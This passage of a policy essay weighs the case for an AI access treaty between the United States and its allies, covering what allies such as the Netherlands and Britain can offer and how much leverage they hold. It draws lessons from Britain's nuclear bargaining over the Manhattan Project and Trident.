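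An access treaty would give the United States binding security rules for its most sensitive technology and leave fewer foreign laboratories for spies to steal from. Allies could also supply things the United States lacks. Belfield lists chip-making in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap energy in France, Canada and Scandinavia. He adds that a rival might fear a surprise attack less from a joint project, because the project's leader would find it hard to plan one without the partners noticing.

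The forbearance clause might add little to these gains, because Washington can already restrain an ally by limiting its supply of chips. Offering access in exchange for restraint would still make sense if coercion pushed allies to build their own supply chain.

An ally without a frontier model can still bargain if it has something else the supplier wants. The Dutch have ASML, and Britain has its testers at AISI. An ally with nothing comparable can still be a customer. The Next Web reports that in June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But their access depends on Anthropic's decisions and American export rules, and a small state would have little power to change either.

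Britain's nuclear history suggests that an ally should bargain early. In 1941 British scientists thought they were ahead, and the government was unenthusiastic when Roosevelt proposed a joint project, as Brown recounts. A year later the Manhattan Project was growing fast, and Britain could not afford the plants it needed. By 1943 Britain was asking to be let back in.

Britain later recovered some bargaining power through its own warhead work. According to the 1987 memorandum to the defence secretary that Stewart transcribes, completing the Chevaline warhead and testing advanced designs had given Britain "the key to unlock the nuclear aspects" of Trident. An ally that dismissed its model builders to get an AI treaty might lack similar bargaining power when the treaty came up for renewal.
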